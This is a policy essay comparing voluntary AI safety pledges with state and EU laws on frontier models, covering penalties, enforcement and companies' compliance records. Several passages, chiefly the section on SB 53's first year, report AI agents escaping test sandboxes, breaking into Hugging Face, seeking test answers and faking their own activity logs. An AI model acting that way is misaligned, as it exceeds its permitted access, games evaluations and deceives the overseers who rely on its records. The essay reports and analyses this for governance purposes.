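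Legislators more or less admitted that their safety framework requirements copied what companies were already doing. The California Legislature declared in SB 53 that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate bill repeats this finding almost word for word. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's comparison of the three state laws, approves of this approach and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

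Even SB 53 contains some new duties. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The White House commitments focused on releases, but a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. SB 53 also protects employees who handle serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. This would have mattered to Saunders and Kokotajlo, given what they alleged about OpenAI's treatment of departing staff.

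The duty to report incidents is weaker than it appears in the table, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition. SB 1047 would have covered the theft or escape of weights, or a model acting without a user's request, whenever this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

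That difference became important in 2026. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for instance by escaping the environments meant to contain them. Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. SB 53 probably does not require companies to report most of these incidents, and SB 1047 might have required them to report many more. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that work remains to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

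### Where SB 1047 went beyond the pledges

SB 1047 would have changed who decides whether a model is safe enough. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk threshold and judges whether its models stay within it. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the attorney general sued, a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

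SB 1047 listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. None would be conclusive. A company whose model can help a novice make a pathogen keeps its Seoul promise if it adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk to be below its own threshold. Under the bill, a court could still have found the release unlawful, perhaps because rivals with similar models screened their users and this company did not.

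Wiener argued that the companies were refusing to be held to their own word, but none of them had promised at Seoul to let a court set the threshold. A critic can reply that an executive who feared catastrophe should welcome a stricter judge than himself. That may be true, but it is a different argument from Wiener's.

The shutdown duty was also new. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model it controlled. It would also have had to describe in detail when it would do this, and to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This was probably not much of a burden for a company that runs its models on its own servers. The duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so the bill did not require anyone to recall copies that outsiders had downloaded. That limit addressed one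 possible objection from companies that release their weights, though they would still have had to take care over what other people might do with the copies.

Several further provisions had no equivalent in the pledges:

- An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026, with access to unredacted material.
- The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement describing the harms the model might cause and the chance that the company's precautions would fail.
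- Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their work.
- A new state board would have had to approve updated rules on which models the law covered.

The bill would also have let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, as well as a penalty. It would have voided any contract that tried to shift liability for a violation to a customer. A court could have made affiliated companies pay jointly if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability.

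SB 1047 would therefore have added more than enforcement. A company willing to be held to its pledges could still have objected to the court's standard, the annual audit or the rules on damages. That doesn't show that any particular company opposed the bill for those reasons, but it means that opposition alone doesn't prove that a company was unwilling to keep its pledges. SB 53 is a much better test of that willingness because it adds less to the pledges.

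### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside assessors played.

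Among other things, the law punishes a large developer for failing to comply "with its own frontier AI framework". It does not set a threshold or prescribe a test. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model with a certain hacking ability until an outside team has tested the safeguards, then releases one without that test. Since 2026, breaking that promise has been against the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the release was dangerous.

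Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and gives public bodies some means of checking what they claim. The weakness is that companies have a legal reason to promise less, because the attorney general can check fewer things in a vague framework than in one full of exact thresholds. New York asks for slightly more, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

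SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is close to what the Seoul text allows. A developer might even try to relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later, although the attorney general could argue that the version published at the time of release was the binding one. SB 53 does much less to stop a company from openly weakening its framework than to stop it from quietly ignoring it.

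The first public accusation came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. Nolan wrote that a violation could have exposed the company to millions of dollars in fines. Fines that large would require several violations, because the cap is $1 million for each. The group could not take its accusation to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

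SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Before 2026, only general laws on deception covered an executive's public claim that a model was safe or that the company was following its framework. False claims of this kind now carry a specific penalty if the company is a large developer. The rule is directly relevant to whether executives mean what they say, but it hardly applies to forecasts that AI in general might cause extinction, because it concerns the company's own models.

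SB 53 can make federal guidance on incident reporting legally binding. California's emergency office may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A company that declares it will follow that document then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. If the company then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law, even if the federal document was only guidance.

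Illinois has added an annual outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond California and New York. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's other transparency rules, but does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company with lax rules could pass.

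MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of the New York law also included third-party audits, along with whistleblower protections, but that the final law has neither.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a company risks by breaking a pledge and what it risks by breaking a law with the same requirements. Penalties are the easiest part of this gap to measure.

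| Instrument | Main enforcer | Maximum penalty | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | Nobody | None | None under the pledge itself |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations; also damages and court orders | Employees could seek court orders over retaliation |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Protected staff can sue over retaliation; no express bar on other suits |
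| RAISE Act as amended | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Expressly creates none |
| Illinois law | Illinois's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Expressly creates none |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Creates no right to damages |

SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped paperwork without causing such harm or threat would not have faced them, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

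The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendment cut both by 90%, to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main Illinois duties start a year after that. So in December 2026, California and the EU are the only places in the table where a frontier developer can already be fined for breaking these safety rules.

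From January, New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's owners, addresses and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The rule superficially resembles the licence Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, but nothing in that section lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. Illinois has a similar rule.

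### What the fines are worth

The next table shows the maximum fines as a share of revenue for a hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute. The SB 1047 fine is based on a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. The last column multiplies each fine by a one-in-five chance that the authorities discover the violation and win their case. I invented that chance for the example because there have been too few cases so far to estimate it.

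| Maximum fine | Amount | Equivalent revenue | Average cost at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $200,000 |
| RAISE or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $600,000 |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 17.5 hours | $20 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 2.2 days | $60 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $300 million |

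These figures need to be compared with what a company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose its framework calls for two more weeks of tests on a new model that will bring in a tenth of its revenue. If it skips the tests, it gains about $190 million in sales. An SB 53 fine would cost it, on average, about a thousandth of that. Even if every violation were certain to be discovered, the attorney general would need to prove more than 190 separate violations to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of punishment were above about 13 per cent.

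This rough calculation exaggerates the gain, because it counts sales rather than profit and assumes that customers who would have bought during those two weeks never buy later. It also uses the maximum fine every time, although each of the state laws ties the amount to how serious the violation was. But no reasonable correction would make $1 million a worrying amount for a company of this size.

Because the fines under a law like SB 53 are small, a company that resisted it could not plausibly have done so out of fear of them. It must have disliked something else about the law or worried about what would follow it. The small fines also make a company's acceptance of such a law weak evidence that it fears catastrophe.

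### What breaking a pledge can cost

A company that breaks a pledge still faces some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and states have their own consumer-protection laws. But the promise has to be specific enough to be false. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information, and easier to prove that it had released a model without a test it had told customers it always ran. Deception law also punishes the misleading statement rather than the dangerous act, so a company that publicly withdraws a promise before breaking it may not have deceived anyone.

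Securities law works in a similar way. A listed company such as Microsoft or Meta may not mislead investors about facts that matter to the value of its shares, and shareholders who lose money as a result can sue. American courts tend to dismiss lawsuits based on vaguely optimistic statements, such as "We take safety seriously", which lawyers call puffery. But a company could be liable for a factual statement such as "We did not release any model that crossed our threshold" if it knew the statement was false and investors relied on it.

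A pledge to the public is not usually a contract, because nobody has given the developer anything in exchange. A developer can still put the same promise into a contract with a bank or a government department, which could then sue or stop paying if the developer broke the promise. The testing agreements with the American government are not legally binding, so they do not have this effect.

A company caught breaking its word may also lose customers and staff, and legislators may be less willing to accept its next promise. This damage to its reputation could far exceed any state fine. It would arise under a law as well as under a pledge, but only if somebody found out about the breach. A law can make that more likely, so reputation can still contribute to the enforcement gap.

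### Why the gap is larger than the fines

For a rich company, the legal duties that bring violations to light may deter more than the fine does. In a made-up example whose proportions seem about right, public exposure of a broken safety promise would cost a developer $500 million in lost business. If the promise is only a pledge, outsiders have a one-in-twenty chance of discovering the breach, so the average cost of breaking it is $25 million. A law that adds incident reports, whistleblower protections and perhaps an auditor raises the chance to one in five and the average cost to $100 million. That is an increase of $75 million, while the fine adds an average of $200,000.

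In Saunders and Kokotajlo's terms, the Illinois law is strong on making companies show that they keep their commitments but weak on punishing them if they don't. An executive who meant to follow his company's framework would lose little from an audit beyond its cost and some risk to trade secrets, which the law lets the company protect with security rules and redactions.

Court orders can also cost more than fines. For the developer in the example, an order delaying its new model by two weeks would cost about $190 million in sales, as much as the extra tests it wanted to avoid. SB 1047 expressly allowed such orders. SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law let the attorney general seek civil penalties for breaches of the safety rules. They do not mention orders to stop a release, though the attorney general may have other powers under general law. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's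 sale or have it withdrawn. For a global company, that is probably a worse threat than losing eleven days of revenue.

A lawsuit also brings discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Internal messages and test results that a company would never publish may then reach its opponents, and sometimes the public. This can hurt honest companies too, because a frank email about a risk can look terrible in court even if the company dealt with the risk properly. Discovery could also provide much better evidence of what executives privately believe than their lobbying does.

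Even where a law does not let private plaintiffs sue over a violation, they may be able to use the violation to support a different claim. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and in many American states breaching a safety statute can help prove this. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that New York and Illinois expressly deny any private right of action, while California has no comparable clause. A plaintiff in California therefore has somewhat more room to argue that a breach of SB 53 supports a claim under another law, though companies can't know how far courts will accept this argument until someone tries it.

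People can already bring such cases without a safety statute. National Law Review describes a consolidated product-liability action against OpenAI in California and a separate suit on behalf of a victim of an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A mother also sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son died by suicide, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss all of her claims, which included negligence and deceptive practices. These plaintiffs did not need a White House pledge to sue, but a company's published safety promises could become evidence of what it knew and considered reasonable.

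Florida is not one of the three states that had passed a frontier safety law by July 2026, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest in using general law against a frontier developer. In June he sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that it had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT and failed to warn people of its dangers. He also asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. A federal judge sent the case back to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

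On 28 September Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting its product's safety and accuracy. His evidence included the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites. If a judge granted the first request, a consumer-protection law that predates these models would restrict their development more than SB 53 does.

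The motion also used OpenAI's own warnings against it. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. This challenge treats conduct as evidence of belief, and it has the same difficulty as that argument had with SB 1047. An injunction would bind only OpenAI. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for the company, told Walker and Lotz that it wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A developer that sincerely feared the race could refuse to join the request for that reason, but it could not give the same reason for opposing a statute that also bound its rivals.

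## Have the pledges been kept?

How much safety a company gives up by choosing a pledge over a law depends on whether it keeps the pledge. If a developer tests its models as carefully under a pledge as it would under a law, an executive who fears catastrophe loses almost nothing by choosing the pledge, so his choice is weak evidence about his fears. The choice is stronger evidence if companies tend to drop pledges once they become expensive to keep, because he has then chosen the arrangement that is likely to fail when it is most needed.

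The record since 2023 fits the second description better, though less neatly than critics suggest. Companies have mostly kept the promises that were cheap and easy for outsiders to check, but they have done worse on the expensive ones. For several of the promises, nobody outside the companies knows whether they have been kept.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The fullest check on the 2023 pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. They scored all sixteen signatories on 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. A company earned the point for an indicator only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately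 and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. All four settled the rest by discussion, and they traced much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four. The table shows the six highest-scoring companies, all of which belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.

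| Company | All indicators | Red-teaming | Sharing information | Protecting weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 75% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 75% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 75% | 0% | 71% |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% | 35% | 53% | 17% | 64% |

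Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those eleven had few weights to guard, but that does not explain Meta's zero. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets full marks in its tables. Counting that score would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero.

Red-teaming matters more for preventing catastrophe, but its results were not much better. Only seven companies could show that their own staff attacked their models to look for dangers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show tests covering every risk on the White House list, from biological weapons to self-copying. They were also the only ones to earn the point for sharing private information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

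The high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise their models.

The study measures disclosure, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A company might have a good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights, and only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues say they gave credit for constructive steps even where a company was also doing something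 that contradicted them.

The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and the authors suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. A laboratory that had always attacked its own models before release earned the same points as one that started doing so because of the White House. If most of the good scores come from laboratories that already followed such practices, the pledge had little effect on conduct even where companies kept it.

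### Government testers and late reports

The earliest public dispute over whether companies had kept a pledge was about British testers' access to models. Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, that most of the leading laboratories had not let the British institute test their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Bletchley statement recorded only an "ambition", so it is hard to say that anyone broke a promise, although British ministers had given the impression that they had secured this access. By the end of the year the British and American institutes had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, without any law requiring the companies to allow it.

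The companies have less of a defence for late or missing safety reports, because in the White House text they did promise a report on every significant new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report of its own, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both explanations are arguable, because the pledge covered only models more powerful than the frontier and did not define a release. With terms that loose, a company needed to say little to excuse itself. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their summaries by the time they release a new frontier model, so a three-week delay could now lead to a fine.

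### Who met the Seoul deadline

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts how many of the Seoul signatories have published the safety frameworks they promised to publish by February 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025, including all the main American developers. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which METR (2025) mentions in a note but does not count. The other six signatories (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute) had published nothing METR recognised, ten months after the deadline.

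Several of the twelve published only in the last days before the Paris summit, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI's document as a draft. Still, that a majority published is a respectable result for a promise without a penalty, though publishing a document was the easiest of the Seoul commitments to keep.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used a stricter test, comparing what each of the original sixteen signatories had done with every part of what it had promised. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least part of their pledge. Meta had a framework by then, so METR counts it as having published, but The Midas Project counts it as having failed. Both can be right, because a framework published by the deadline still falls short of the commitment if it leaves out a threshold or does not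 explain who checks the company's work.

Some frameworks also let the company relax its precautions if its rivals do. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 version that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The Seoul text's promise to stop has no such exception.

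Such a clause makes the promise to stop weakest in a close race between careless companies, which is roughly the situation the executives have said they fear. It isn't proof of bad faith, since a developer might sincerely believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models"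 if the company's scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the more ambitious precautions are now among the recommendations. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and will grade its own progress on them, but Anthropic (2026) describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment when a model's development outpaced its safety measures. The policy still includes a weaker pause. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a hostile account, this pause applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide, roughly, both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is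 significant.

In return, Anthropic promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing blacked out, and publish their assessment. That requirement didn't apply to any of its models at the time, though the company said it was already running trials.

Anthropic said it had expected a model to cross a danger threshold visibly enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

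Anthropic also said that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the blog post as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor, citing Time, quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

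The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

The critics have a good point about timing. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its October 2024 policy already said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could have waited to see whether a rival did this. By removing the commitment in advance, it avoided having to show publicly that the condition had been met.

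In Anthropic's defense, it had followed the policy when it first became demanding. It activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says it could have kept its promise in name by defining the next levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing the promise is more honest than that, and the Seoul text's clause on evolving approaches arguably permits it.

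So Anthropic probably didn't violate the Seoul text. It is still the clearest example of the weakness in a pledge, because it kept the parts it said it could carry out "at reasonable costs" and withdrew the part that might have stopped it from building a model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

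SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, but the law allowed it because developers may rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic also says it addresses the requirements of laws like SB 53 through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can apparently keep its more ambitious promises in one document and its legal obligations in another. If so, the attorney general may be able to enforce only the second, and a law meant to make voluntary promises binding could fail to cover the ones that people most want enforced. Anthropic revised its scaling policy three more times by the end of May, according to its published list of versions.

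### The first year of SB 53

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was an early test of whether a company's framework means more once a law backs it. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI promises in its framework not to release such a model without safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company listed several, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards in case the model itself deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put these in place.

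OpenAI replied that it needed those extra safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. It also told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, although it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

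OpenAI complied only if its reading is right. Otherwise, it released a model in breach of its framework and explained the breach away in a document issued the same week. A regulator could have settled the matter, but the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

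The second test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to the outside, used it to reach the internet, and searched for the answers to the hacking test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 700 agents joined the attack and that they faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

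None of this triggered a report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been hurt, and the law's narrow definition of an incident excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The second reason was perhaps open to dispute, since OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not the faking of logs. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

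The public therefore knows about the attack mostly from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts, and OpenAI let METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate. This was more than they were legally required to disclose. But the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Outsiders who investigate by invitation have to accept such terms, unlike an auditor or prosecutor with legal powers.

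California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried using such powers. He opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

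The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because the unfair competition law can cover breaches of other statutes. But the complaint's opening pages rely on something closer to a pledge. They allege that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If that argument succeeds, OpenAI will be liable for a false safety assurance that no statute had required it to give.

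No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. This could mean that companies are obeying the law, that its duties are too light to break, or that the state can't detect violations. The public can't yet reliably tell which. Large developers send the state summaries of their internal risks, but these don't have to be made public. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state's first annual report on safety incidents is not due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals.

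So far, the law has produced better records, in the frameworks and test results that large developers must now publish, but no clear improvement in conduct. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, so they would not call that a failure. But in 2026 the records were thinnest on what models did inside the companies before release, which is where they mattered most. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

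An executive who preferred the Seoul pledge to SB 53 gave up less safety than the words "pledge" and "law" suggest, since both let his company lower its own standards if it explains why. He mainly avoided a prosecutor who could ask whether the company had followed the standards it still had. SB 1047 would have left companies less freedom to lower their standards, because it would have required yearly audits and let a court judge the risk. A company that chose the pledge over that bill was therefore keeping a freedom that companies have since used.

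## How did each company respond when the duties were proposed as law?

Not every company chose the pledge over SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic came to think it would probably do more good than harm, and Elon Musk endorsed it. OpenAI sought an exemption from California's rules in August 2025, but by the following May it was supporting a stricter law in Illinois. Premise 4 of the argument, that the companies did not want their promises enforced, may therefore be true of a company one year and false the next.

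### SB 1047

OpenAI objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, setting the rules. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in the letter of 21 August 2024 that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to manage. He also wrote that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, though states could still legislate on deepfakes or bias in hiring. His list of existing federal work on AI safety included the voluntary commitments OpenAI had made at the White House.

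If OpenAI had objected only to regulation by California, it would probably have backed binding rules in Congress, but Kwon's letter contains little evidence that it wanted them soon. Kwon named three federal bills that the company supported. As he described them, one gave congressional backing to the American testing institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third paid for education and training. None would have required a developer to test a model. This doesn't prove that OpenAI would have fought a federal mandate, since Congress was nowhere near passing one.

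Meta criticized the bill's contents. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener in June 2024 that he was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also had a business reason to oppose the bill that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked. It gives away the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times, and it argued that developers would stop releasing weights if they were held responsible for what others did with the copies.

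Weeks earlier, in Seoul, Meta had promised to set its own risk thresholds and keep to them, so it could hardly claim that doing so was impossible. Sherman's complaint makes most sense as an objection to letting a court judge the result.

Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended", meaning that changes might win its support. It warned legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent long letters but wrote little about the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Opponents focused on the testing requirements and their cost.

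Anthropic's complaint was more specific than any of these. On 23 July, in a letter headed "Support If Amended", Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the state assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Hank Dempsey, who led its work on state policy, accepted that pledges were not enough, writing that the private sector lacks "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". He objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer over poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. He thought the science of AI safety was too young for that. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

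Under Dempsey's alternative, each company would write and publish its own safety protocol. The state could act at once if the company failed to publish or implement the protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would not judge the protocol's quality. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability for the damage, even if a terrorist was also partly responsible.

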